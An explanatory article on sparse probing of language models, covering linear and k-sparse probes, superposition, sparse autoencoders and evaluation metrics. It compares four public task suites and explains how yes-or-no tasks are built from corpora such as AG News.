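# Sparse probing as a benchmark: testing what language models represent with yes-or-no tasks built from public text

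## What is sparse probing, and why does it need many labelled datasets?

Sparse probing is a method for finding out what a language model represents internally, and where. A researcher collects texts with a yes-or-no label (is this review positive? is this sentence in French?), runs them through the model, records the numbers it computes internally, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from only a few of those numbers. If the classifier can predict the label on texts it wasn't trained on, those few numbers may be where the model represents the property. A task is one labelled set of texts, split into a training part and a test part, and a suite is a fixed collection of tasks. Researchers use suites as benchmarks, mostly to compare ways of decomposing a model's internal numbers.

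### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and for every token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, proposed sparse probing for language models of this design. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately, and the MLPs together hold about two thirds of a model's parameters. Leaving aside a normalizing step, an MLP takes the token's vector $h$ and computes

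$$a = \phi(Wh + c),$$

where $W$ and $c$ are learned weights and $\phi$ acts on each entry by itself, pushing negative values to zero or close to it. Each entry of $a$ is the output of one neuron. The smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, with 70 million parameters, has about 12,000 neurons across all its layers; their largest, with 6.9 billion, has about 524,000.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. It may be the neuron outputs or the residual stream. Because a text has many tokens, the researcher has to choose one vector to represent it, such as the last token's activation or the average activation across all tokens.

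### Linear probes

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label of the text. The usual choice is logistic regression. Write $x$ for the activation and $y$ for the label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The probe has one weight for every coordinate of $x$, plus a constant $b$, and it turns their weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

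A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ with the lowest average cross-entropy, $-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Training does not change the language model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they can take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it.

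A linear probe measures how easily a very simple classifier can extract a property, so a low score does not mean that the information is absent. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 99% of validation images when they used the input and 31% when they used the last block of layers, even though no layer can contain more information about the image than the image itself does. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The printout contains everything about the lion, but a person could not find it there in time to run.

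A dense probe can use every coordinate of the activation. If it predicts sentiment well, sentiment is linearly readable at that layer. But we learn little about where in the layer the information is, because the probe's weights typically spread over all the coordinates and many coordinates carry overlapping information. The result doesn't show that training put the information there either. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, and the random layers alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%.

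*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, raises two further doubts. First, the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang tested for this in 2019 by giving words random labels, which a probe can only memorize. Flexible nonlinear probes did well on the random labels too, while linear ones mostly did not. Second, the model may not use what the probe finds. In some experiments, removing a property from a model's activations did little damage to its predictions, even though probes had detected that property with high accuracy.

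### Restricting the probe to k units

A k-sparse probe is the same classifier with at most $k$ nonzero weights. Values of $k$ between 1 and 128 are common. The researcher has to find the $k$ coordinates that best predict the label. For $k = 3$, a layer of 512 neurons has about 22 million possible combinations, so researchers usually use fast ranking rules instead of an exhaustive search.

The constraint lets researchers test particular neurons instead of a whole layer, where a neuron is one coordinate that can be read on its own. With $k=1$, a good score means that a single neuron tracks the label. Raising $k$ shows how many neurons it takes before the score stops improving. The constraint also makes memorization less of a concern, because a classifier with one weight and one constant has very little capacity to solve the task itself.

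Gurnee and colleagues probed neurons because the function $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with single neurons. The coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, since one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes.

A jump in score between $k=1$ and $k=3$ is hard to interpret because different kinds of neurons can produce it. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a "living female soccer player". A model might have one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. No single neuron would then predict the label well, but the three together would, even though each has one clear meaning. The same pattern of scores also appears when three neurons each respond to many unrelated things and only their sum is informative.

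### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call them polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the activation space and letting the directions overlap. A space of $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ directions at right angles to each other, so with more than $d$ concepts, some directions must overlap.

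A small example shows why this can work. Suppose activations have two coordinates and represent three concepts, whose directions $d_1, d_2, d_3$ have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is then $-0.5$. If only the first concept is present, the activation is $d_1$, and its dot products with the three directions are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. Setting the negative values to zero gives the exact answer. If two concepts are present, the same procedure finds the right two but at half their strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector. The scheme works as long as few concepts occur at once, which seems a fair assumption for most concepts in text. For example, few sentences are about Korean, tax law and football all at once.

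*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks do arrange features in this way, including in triangles, but cautioned that it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A recent review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), emphasizes that a concept in superposition is useful only to the extent that something can recover its value despite the interference. A purely linear readout needs far more dimensions to do this than one that can set small values to zero. Sparse probing provided evidence from full language models. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" and found many that seemed almost perfect on the probing data. On a much wider sample of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three of them separated "social security" from nearly everything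 else.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions and neurons mix them, one would rather read the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find them without any labels. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the encoder and decoder are

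$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. Training minimizes $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term measures the error in $\hat{x}$, the copy of the activation $x$, and the second, the sum of the latents' values, pushes as many of them as possible to zero. In the example with three directions, an encoder whose rows are $d_1, d_2, d_3$ and a decoder whose columns are the same vectors would work. Given the activation $d_1$, the latents are $(1, 0, 0)$ and the copy is exact.

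Two numbers describe the size of an SAE. Width is the number of latents, three in the example. L0 is the average number of latents that are non-zero on a token, one in the example if concepts never occur together. Real SAEs are far wider than the activations they rewrite. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues built one with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues also replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so that the designer chooses L0 directly. (They write $k$ for that number. It has nothing to do with the $k$ of a k-sparse probe.)

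Nothing in the training objective guarantees that a latent matches a concept a person would recognize. Gao and colleagues point to the extreme case: an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could copy every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, and it would have found no structure at all. Reconstruction and L0 therefore cannot settle whether an SAE is any good, and nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check it against. Labelled text is a substitute. If people agree that sentiment and language identity are things a model ought to represent, then a good SAE should have a latent for each, and a 1-sparse probe can look for it. In their version, Gao and colleagues fit a logistic probe to every latent $z_i$ in turn and keep the best result for the task:

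$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log\big(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\big].$$

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Cross-entropy is convenient for training but hard to interpret, and most studies report something else. Accuracy is the share of test texts that the probe classifies correctly. It misleads when one answer is rare: if 50 of 1,000 texts are positive, a probe that always answers no has an accuracy of 95%. F1 avoids this by looking only at how the probe handles the positive class. Precision is the share of the probe's yes answers that are right, recall is the share of the truly positive texts that it catches, and

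$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The always-no probe finds no positive examples, so its recall is 0 and its F1 counts as 0. Gurnee and colleagues use F1 as their main score, but they also look at precision and recall separately to interpret what a neuron represents. A neuron with high precision and low recall for French may respond only to French nouns. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things.

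Accuracy and F1 both depend on a threshold, the probability above which the probe's answer counts as yes. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive text a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores three positive texts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative texts 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs:

| | Negative, 0.7 | Negative, 0.3 | Negative, 0.2 |
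|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.9 | right | right | right |
| Positive, 0.6 | wrong | right | right |
| Positive, 0.4 | wrong | right | right |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe gets four of six texts right, for an accuracy of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises accuracy to 0.83 and F1 to 0.86 but leaves the AUC unchanged. A pair with equal scores counts as half, which matters for latents because a typical latent is exactly zero on most texts. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 regardless of the share of positives.

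### Why the answers are yes or no

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that binary tasks suit latents because researchers mostly think of a latent as either present in a text or not. When a dataset had many classes, such as programming languages, Gurnee and colleagues turned each class into a one-versus-rest task, for example Python against all other languages.

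Binary tasks also make it easier to average results, because their AUCs share one scale. Random guessing scores quite differently on a six-way task and a thousand-way task, so an average over them means little. However, suites of binary tasks leave out properties that come in degrees, and Gurnee and colleagues say they are not confident their findings would carry over to continuous features.

### Why one task is not enough

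In the six-text example, if a unit's values are unrelated to the label, the three positives can fall among the six ranks in 20 equally likely ways, one of which puts all three on top. So among 10,000 such units, about 500 would reach an AUC of 1.0 by chance, and another 500 would put all three positives at the bottom, which a negative weight turns into a perfect score. Larger training sets make these accidents much rarer, and a separate test set reveals most of those that remain.

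But a test set shares the peculiarities of the dataset it comes from, so results on it may not hold for other texts. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues presented as preliminary work, compared probes on SAE latents with probes on raw activations at telling harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. On machine-written test prompts, the latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better, provided the researchers took each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. On human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better with the larger of the two models. So even within one topic, the ranking of the two methods depended on who had written the test prompts.

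Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the comparison on 113 datasets, using only the last token of each text, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of them. They suggest that the earlier dataset may have been one of these few cases, but they could not check because they had no access to it. Alternatively, they suggest, the earlier study may have used too weak a method to combine raw activations across tokens. Either way, the earlier study's result was a poor guide to the results on the 113 datasets.

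The problem gets worse when researchers can choose which datasets to report. If two methods are equally good, which one a given dataset favours is a coin toss. A researcher who tries ten datasets then has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that favours their preferred method, and a paper that reported only that dataset would not look wrong. Fixing the suite of datasets in advance removes this choice.

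More tasks do not always provide proportionally more evidence, because tasks from the same collection are likely to share its quirks. The 100-odd tasks of Gurnee and colleagues, for example, come from ten collections. However many tasks there are, someone also has to choose the labels. Gao and colleagues call this the major limitation of their metric, because it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model to have.

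### How the suites came about

Belinkov traces probing back to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio introduced the term "probe" a year later, for image models. Researchers also built shared collections of tasks for testing sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017) tested such vectors on 12 tasks, including public datasets of film reviews, product reviews and opinions. For the classification tasks, it trained logistic regression on the vectors. *SentEval* (2018) packaged these evaluations with scripts that download and prepare the data, in the hope of making comparisons between research groups fairer.

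Film-review sentiment is complicated to predict, and a good score doesn't show which information the classifier used. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced ten simpler tasks, such as predicting the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, or whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and classes of equal size. For tense, no target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so a classifier could not rely on a memorised list of verbs. Even so, a baseline that used only which words occur in a sentence reached 77.7% on tense, where guessing gives 50%. It could infer the answer from the other verbs, because the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences.

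These suites judged whole vectors. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues tested single neurons instead, and they called for a large library of probing datasets, partly to evaluate new unsupervised methods, which included SAEs. The following year, Gao and colleagues assembled 61 binary datasets and described their metric as similar to Gurnee and colleagues' approach, with $k$ always 1 and latents in place of neurons. *SAEBench* (2025) made sparse probing one of several standard metrics for SAEs, alongside tests of unlearning and of automatically written descriptions of latents. Also in 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets to ask a more sceptical question, which was whether SAEs offer any benefit to someone who needs a probe. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, now recommends this comparison generally,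 with an SAE probe tested against a supervised probe on the original activations and both given the same information.

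## Which collections of tasks exist, and what is in them?

Sparse probing of language models has four main suites. Their builders wanted to know different things, but the suites share many tasks because each group borrowed from earlier ones. (One researcher, Neel Nanda, is a co-author of three of the four papers.)

| Suite | Tasks | Sources | Text length in tokens | Examples | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
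| Gurnee and colleagues, 2023 | 157 | The Pile and a grammar corpus | 24 to 1,024 | From 1,438 texts for all the grammar tasks to 167,959 short ones for the 21 tasks on two-word phrases | Find neurons that track a property, and compare models of different sizes |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 61 | 17 cited sources | Not listed | Not listed | Check whether an SAE has latents for expected concepts |
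| *SAEBench*, 2025 | 35 | 5 datasets | Up to 128 | 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, per task | Compare SAEs with each other |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | 113 | 27 cited sources | 5 to 1,024 | Up to 1,024 for training and at least 100 for testing, per task | Find out whether SAE latents make better probes than raw activations |

A hundred tokens of English is about 75 words, so the texts range from just a name to roughly a page and a half.

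Gurnee and colleagues report over 100 tasks, and adding up the rows in their dataset table gives 157. A few of those tasks are the same task with the yes and no labels swapped. If every politician in a dataset is either a Democrat or a Republican, a probe that finds the Democrats has also found the Republicans, but these are listed as two features in the table.

### The 2023 suite: mostly grammar

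Nearly all the text in the suite of Gurnee and colleagues comes from the Pile, a large public text collection that was also the training data of the models they studied. The exception is the text for the grammar tasks, which comes from a treebank, a corpus in which linguists have marked the grammatical role of every word. (The paper's prose names the Penn Treebank, while its table gives the abbreviation of the English Web Treebank.)

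Grammar accounts for 67 of the 157 features, including parts of speech, relations such as subject and object, and word forms such as the past tense. Another 14 concern LaTeX, the markup language of scientific papers. Examples include whether a token is in a subscript or in a denominator. Eleven are properties of the token's spelling, such as a leading capital or a digit. Another 21 are two-word phrases, and 17 are facts about people named in the text: gender, occupation, sport, political party, and whether the person is alive. Only the remaining 27 features describe a whole passage. These are nine human languages, nine programming languages, and nine sections of the Pile, including court opinions, patents, and e-mails from the energy company Enron.

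Most tasks in the suite are about a particular word, whereas most tasks in the later suites are about a text. This is because Gurnee and colleagues wanted to see which kinds of property have their own neurons and which share neurons, so they needed very different kinds, including trivial ones.

The researchers picked the two-word phrases because they expected them to behave unusually. They explain in an appendix why such phrases suit superposition so well. Two different phrases can't end at the same position in a text, so their directions never have to be active together. The phrases are also simple to detect, because a neuron for "social security" only needs to combine the current word, "security", with the one before it. To detect that a text is in French, a model may have to add up many small pieces of evidence, and the boundary between yes and no is less sharp.

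### What the later suites took over

Gao and colleagues kept all 21 phrases and eight of the facts about people. They also included language identification for the same nine European languages, again using text from the proceedings of the European Parliament. In total, 38 of their 61 tasks have a counterpart in the 2023 suite. They dropped all 67 grammar features, as well as the LaTeX and spelling features.

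The other 23 tasks come from public datasets that researchers had built for other purposes, mainly to test language models. Several use question-answering sets about science, physical common sense or social situations. Four use moral judgements, and four use the topics of AG News, a collection of news articles. Amazon reviews, toxic comments, grammatical acceptability, and text written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, have one task each. One task is to tell ordinary text from base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits.

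*SAEBench* went the other way and used only five datasets, for 35 tasks:

- *Bias in Bios*, short biographies, where the label is the person's profession
- Amazon reviews, with labels for the product category and for sentiment
- Europarl, the parliamentary proceedings, with language as the label
- source code from GitHub, with the programming language as the label
- AG News, with the topic as the label

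Its builders kept the suite small and uniform because sparse probing is one of eight evaluations in the benchmark, and they released the benchmark with more than 200 SAEs to run it on. They cut every text to 128 tokens and fixed the number of examples so that each task takes about the same amount of compute. On a single consumer graphics card, probing takes about 15 minutes to set up and then three minutes per SAE. Keeping the suite small and uniform also limits its variety. None of the 35 tasks involves a two-word phrase or judging whether an answer is correct, and every text is a biography, a review, a speech, a program or a news article.

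### The 113 tasks by domain

The suite of Kantamneni and colleagues covers the most subjects. Its dataset table lists each task with its source but does not group them. Sorting them by subject gives the following:

| Domain | Tasks | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word phrases | 21 | Whether a phrase such as "credit card" or "trial court" is in the text |
| People | 15 | Gender, nationality, occupation, party, sport, whether the person is alive |
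| News | 13 | A subject such as Obama or Iran, the topic, front-page placement, clickbait, fake news |
| Questions and reasoning | 13 | Mostly whether an answer is correct, or what kind of question it is |
| Places | 12 | New York borough, US state, US time zone, country |
| GLUE | 8 | Grammatical acceptability, paraphrase, entailment, sentiment |
| Medicine | 6 | Type of cancer, class of disease |
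| Moral judgement | 5 | Mostly whether an action or a justification is acceptable |
| Reviews and tweets | 5 | Film sentiment, five-star products, worry, happiness, sadness |
| Toxicity, hate speech and spam | 4 | Whether a message is toxic, hateful, offensive or spam |
| Titles of works | 3 | Book, song or film |
| IT support tickets | 3 | Human resources, hardware, administrative rights |
| Code | 3 | C, Python, HTML |
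| AI-written text | 2 | Whether a person or a model wrote it |

GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests from 2019. Its best-known task, entailment, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

The tasks work quite differently, and in some of the paper's examples the prompt is only a name. For the basketball task, "Jimmy Butler" is a positive example and "Steve Balboni", a baseball player, is a negative one. For the Manhattan task, the prompts are places in New York written in capitals, such as "INWOOD BASKETBALL COURTS". These prompts give no context, so a probe can succeed only if the model has learned facts about the name or if the name itself contains a clue.

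For science questions, by contrast, the label depends on whether the answer given is correct. In one prompt, the question is what type of production binary fission is an example of, and the answer, "asexual", is correct. In another, the question is what occurs when light interacts with the atmosphere, and the answer, "prism effect", is wrong. Both prompts have the same form and similar vocabulary, so a latent for "science questions" would not help distinguish them.

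Some tasks have debatable labels. The happiness task consists of tweets, and one positive example is about moving into a new apartment and finding it "so exciting". A tweet from someone calmly enjoying a sweet ("eating polvoron .. yuumm") is a negative example. The dataset has several emotion labels and this tweet presumably got another one, but many readers would call it happy, and a probe that does the same loses points.

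The documentation of the sources varies too. GLUE and the hate-speech data come with published papers. The disease texts are from Kaggle and the clickbait headlines from Hugging Face, two sites where anyone can upload a dataset, and the fake-news data is listed in the table under a username. The labels in these three datasets may be good, but there may be no paper explaining who assigned them and how. Such an explanation matters more for a label like "fake news" than for "written in Python".

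### How uneven the suite is

The 113 tasks are spread unevenly across 27 sources. Thirteen sources contribute one task each, while two contribute 53 between them. Of those 53, 30 come from the 2023 suite (the 21 phrases and nine facts about people). The other 23 come from a later paper by Gurnee and Max Tegmark and cover historical figures, places, works of art and newspaper headlines. Tegmark is also a co-author of the 113-task study.

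The unevenness matters because researchers often report the average over all tasks, in which every task counts equally. The phrases make up 19% of that average, hate speech and toxicity 3%. Suppose a new method raises the AUC by 0.05 on each of the 21 phrases and lowers it by 0.01 on each of the other 92 tasks. The average change is

$$\frac{21 \times 0.05 - 92 \times 0.01}{113} \approx +0.001,$$

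so the method comes out slightly ahead overall while doing worse on four tasks out of five. In the suite of Gao and colleagues the phrases weigh even more, at 34%. What began as a special case for studying superposition is now the largest block in both suites. If one averaged within each source before averaging across sources, the 30 tasks from the 2023 suite would count for 1/27 of the result, or 4%, instead of 27%. Neither weighting is obviously right, but a reader should know which one a number uses.

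The 113 tasks are also not all independent. Kantamneni and colleagues built 48 of them in groups of three, where each task in a group tests for a different class from the same set of labels. One of these 16 groups covers three boroughs of New York, another covers three cancers, and another covers three kinds of support ticket. The three entailment classes (follows, contradicts, neither) cover every case, so the answers to two of the tasks determine the answer to the third. Some subjects also recur across sources. The suite tests gender and being a politician once on historical figures and once on people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and it has two sets of news topics.

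Some of this probably comes from how the suite grew. Kantamneni and colleagues first collected the datasets for other purposes and later discarded some, which is why the task numbers run from 5 to 163 with gaps. Besides the phrases and the facts about people, their suite shares at least ten public datasets with that of Gao and colleagues, including AG News, the moral judgements and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Similar results from the two suites are therefore weaker confirmation than they would be if the suites shared no datasets.

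### Why some tasks are hard on purpose

Kantamneni and colleagues included tasks on which they expected probes to perform poorly, such as front-page headlines and entailment. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post on the same study, says they wanted to avoid "street-lighting effects", the tendency to look where looking is easiest. Sentiment and topic are easy to label and probe, so a suite of such convenient tasks may reveal little about the cases where someone would need a better method.

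They also expected SAE latents to help most on difficult tasks, where a good dense probe is hard to learn, because a short list of meaningful latents would give the classifier a better starting point. On an easy task, if a probe on raw activations already has an AUC of 0.99, no other method can improve on it by more than 0.01, and a suite full of such tasks would make every method look equally good.

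But a task can also be hard because the text does not contain the answer. Take the paper's two example headlines for the front-page task, "Sebelius's Slow-Motion Resignation From the Cabinet" and "MI5 References Emerge in Phone Hacking Lawsuit". Only the one about Sebelius, a US health secretary, made the front page. That decision depended partly on what else happened that day, which can't be learned from the headline. On such a task, all methods have mediocre scores, and the differences between them shrink as they do on a very easy task. Entailment is a better kind of hard task, because a careful reader can usually work out the answer from the two sentences.

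### The sae-probes package

The 113 tasks are available as a Python package called sae-probes. According to its page, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, it works with any SAE that SAELens, a software library for SAEs, can load. The user chooses a language model, a layer and an SAE, and the package computes the activations, trains the probes and writes one results file per task. A second command trains baseline probes on the model's raw activations and writes the results in the same format.

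Kantamneni and colleagues examined probes under standard conditions and with scarce training data, imbalanced classes, wrong labels in the training data, and covariate shift. The package has settings for only the first three, and its page recommends the standard setting for benchmarking. Anyone who wants to test an SAE probe with wrong training labels or on unfamiliar text has to set up that experiment separately.

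This suite and SAEBench also include tasks from each other. *SAEBench* came out as a trial version in December 2024 and as version 1.0 in March 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues credit seven of their tasks to the trial version: five-star Amazon reviews, three programming languages and three AG News topics. SAEBench has added the suite's 113 tasks, and the page of its software package, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, now lists "Sparse Probing (SAE Probes version)" next to the original sparse-probing evaluation. A "sparse probing score from SAEBench" can therefore be an average over 35 tasks or over 113. The two averages also use different texts of different lengths, so they are not comparable.

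### What is missing

**Languages.** The language data in the first three suites comes from the European Parliament, so it covers formal speech in a handful of European languages and leaves out Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. The 113-task suite has no language identification tasks. It uses other languages only in its covariate-shift test, which takes probes trained to find "living room", "social security" and "control group" in English and tests them on text in another language. None of the suites tests for the same concept, such as sentiment or topic, in many languages, although this would be a natural way to check whether a latent stands for the concept or for the English words.

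The longest inputs in these collections are 1,024 tokens, and *SAEBench* stops at 128, which is about one paragraph. Kantamneni and colleagues cut long texts from the start, so the probe receives only the end. Inputs this short are enough to detect spam or identify a programming language, which usually takes only a few lines, but they can't test properties that depend on distant parts of a long text, such as whether the end of a contract contradicts its beginning.

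Gao and colleagues have one task for detecting GPT-2's output, and the 113-task suite has two for detecting AI-written text, at least one of which uses text from the GPT-3 family. These models are all several generations old. More importantly, the tasks only test who wrote a finished text. The toxicity task in the 113-task suite is closer to how people use language models, because its messages come from real conversations between users and an AI system, but it too covers only the content of a message. No task tests what a model was doing while it produced an answer, such as whether it was guessing.

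**Safety-relevant behaviour.** *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* mentions probes for truthfulness, self-awareness and deception as practical reasons to care about probing. Of these, the 113 tasks cover only truthfulness, through questions with right and wrong answers. They test whether a probe can tell a false statement from a true one, not whether it can tell when a model is stating something it represents as false. The tasks on hate speech, toxicity and moral judgement concern what people wrote, and the five datasets behind SAEBench's original 35 tasks contain nothing closer to deception by a model. These suites can show how a probing method does on reviews, headlines and place names, but researchers would need new labelled data to find out whether it detects deception.

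## How is a public text corpus turned into yes-or-no tasks?

AG News is a collection of news items, each labeled by topic as World, Sports, Business, or Science and Technology. Three of the four main suites include it. Turning it into a task such as "is this item about sports?" requires several small decisions, most of which affect the scores.

### Choosing the label

The standard method is one-versus-rest, where each label becomes a task of separating the texts with that label from all the others. AG News has four labels, so it gives four tasks. Gao and colleagues use all four, and Kantamneni and colleagues use three. This method needs no new labelling, but the tasks depend on the original labellers' decisions. For example, an item about a football club selling shares can have only one label. If that label is Business, the item is a negative example in the sports task, and a latent for sports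 scores lower for activating on it.

Gurnee and colleagues took labels from several kinds of sources. They used human annotation for grammar, and metadata for human languages and sections of the Pile. For example, documents from the French part of the parliamentary proceedings were labeled French. For programming languages, they ran a program that recognizes code and kept only files it classified with more than 90% confidence. For facts about people, they searched the Pile for names listed in Wikidata and copied the labels from that database.

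Human labels are usually closest to the concept, but they are expensive. The grammar tasks, which use human labels, have 1,438 texts in total, while the language tasks, which use labels from metadata, have 28,084. Metadata is plentiful and often very accurate, but it may record something slightly different from what the researcher wants to know. For example, a five-star rating records how satisfied a customer was, but the accompanying review may be mostly complaints about the delivery.

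Dropping the files that the code recognizer classifies with low confidence removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the difficult files, so the remaining task is easier than recognizing programming languages in general. Wikidata labels can be wrong because people share names. When several entries had the same name, Gurnee and colleagues used the one with the most recorded properties as a rough guess at who the text was about, so a passage about a lesser-known namesake gets the wrong person's occupation.

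### Where the corpus comes from

The same trade-off between quantity and quality applies to whole datasets. Undocumented uploads far outnumber corpora with a published paper, and they cover subjects that academic corpora don't. Kantamneni and colleagues took 17 of their 113 tasks from seven Kaggle pages, which they cite only by uploader, title and web address. These tasks cover spam, AI-written text, news topics, cancer types, disease classes, emotions in tweets, and IT support tickets. Without these uploads, the suite would have no tasks on classifying diseases or support tickets.

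It is hard to find out whether the texts in an uploaded dataset were copied from another public dataset. If they were, two tasks that look independent may share texts. The uploader can also change or delete the dataset, and then nobody can rebuild the task from the original.

Licensing is another problem. Someone who uploads a collection of tweets usually didn't write them, so the licence on the upload doesn't establish what the people who wrote the tweets have allowed. Code from GitHub comes with a different licence for each project. The package description, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, includes instructions and a paper to cite but no terms of use for the texts. This may not matter much to a researcher running the benchmark privately, but it matters more to a company or anyone who wants to pass the texts on. *SentEval* instead distributed scripts that download the data, which avoids republishing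 it, but the scripts fail when a source disappears.

### Choosing the negatives

The positive examples for a business task are the news items labeled Business. The researcher chooses the negative examples, which determine what the probe must distinguish from business news.

| Negatives for the business task | What is enough for a high score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text, such as recipes | Recognizing news |
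| World, Sports, and Science and Technology | Recognizing business news, with some confusion over technology companies |
| Science and Technology only | Telling a company's results from its products |

Each choice of negative examples rules out one wrong interpretation of a neuron and leaves others open. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron for politicians. If the dataset consists only of names, some of politicians and some of other people, a neuron that responds to all political content, including "The Democratic Party", will look like a neuron for politicians. If the negative examples are random words instead, a neuron that responds to any person will look like one, because few random words are names.

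For AUC, the effect of the negatives is easy to calculate. AUC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative text, so for a fixed probe the AUC against a mixture of classes is the weighted average of its AUCs against each class:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_c \pi_c \,\text{AUC}_c,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of the negatives that belong to class $c$. Suppose a business probe has an AUC of 0.99 against World, 0.99 against Sports and 0.84 against Science and Technology. With equal shares, the one-versus-rest AUC is 0.94. If half the negatives are technology items it drops to 0.915, and if all of them are it drops to 0.84. Nothing about the probe or the model has changed. A single one-versus-rest score can therefore hide a serious confusion between two classes, and the more easy classes a dataset has, the better it hides it.

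For two-word phrases, Gurnee and colleagues used negatives that share one word with the phrase. They started from the thousand most common word pairs, dropped any in which one word predicts the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, and then picked by hand the pairs that mean something quite different from their parts. Each phrase's dataset has 2,000 short passages that end with the phrase, 4,000 that end with the same first word but a different second word, and 4,000 that end with the same second word but a different first word. For "social security", negatives might end in "social media" or "national security".

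A neuron that fires on the word "security" fires on every positive passage and half of the negatives. Half of the positive-negative pairs are ties and the rest are in the right order, so its AUC is 0.75, but its F1 is only 0.5. Against random passages, which rarely end in "security", the same neuron would have an AUC close to 1 and look like a detector for the phrase.

But a dataset with only close negatives doesn't test whether a neuron also fires on unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues call the "social security" task easy because the probe only has to separate that phrase from phrases that share a word with it. Neurons that also fire on many unrelated phrases could therefore look almost perfect. For numerators in LaTeX formulas, the researchers took half of the negatives from denominators and half from random tokens. That mixture seems a good default, though it would be better to also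 report the score on each half separately where possible, because the average has the problem described above.

Changing the negatives is also the simplest way to adjust a task that is too easy or too hard to separate the methods. Replacing easy negatives with ones more similar to the positives can reveal differences between methods, but if the negatives are too similar, every method scores close to 0.5. If a researcher tries many versions and keeps those on which a standard probe scores, say, 0.8, that probe should at least not be one of the methods being compared, because its own performance would then determine which tasks are kept.

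### Balancing the classes

If the four topics are equally common, the sports task has 25% positives. Gurnee and colleagues mostly kept the proportions that one-versus-rest produces, such as 11% positives for each of nine languages and 17% for each of six occupations. Kantamneni and colleagues balanced the classes in their standard setting. With 1,024 training texts, a balanced sports task has 512 texts about sports and around 171 about each of the other three topics.

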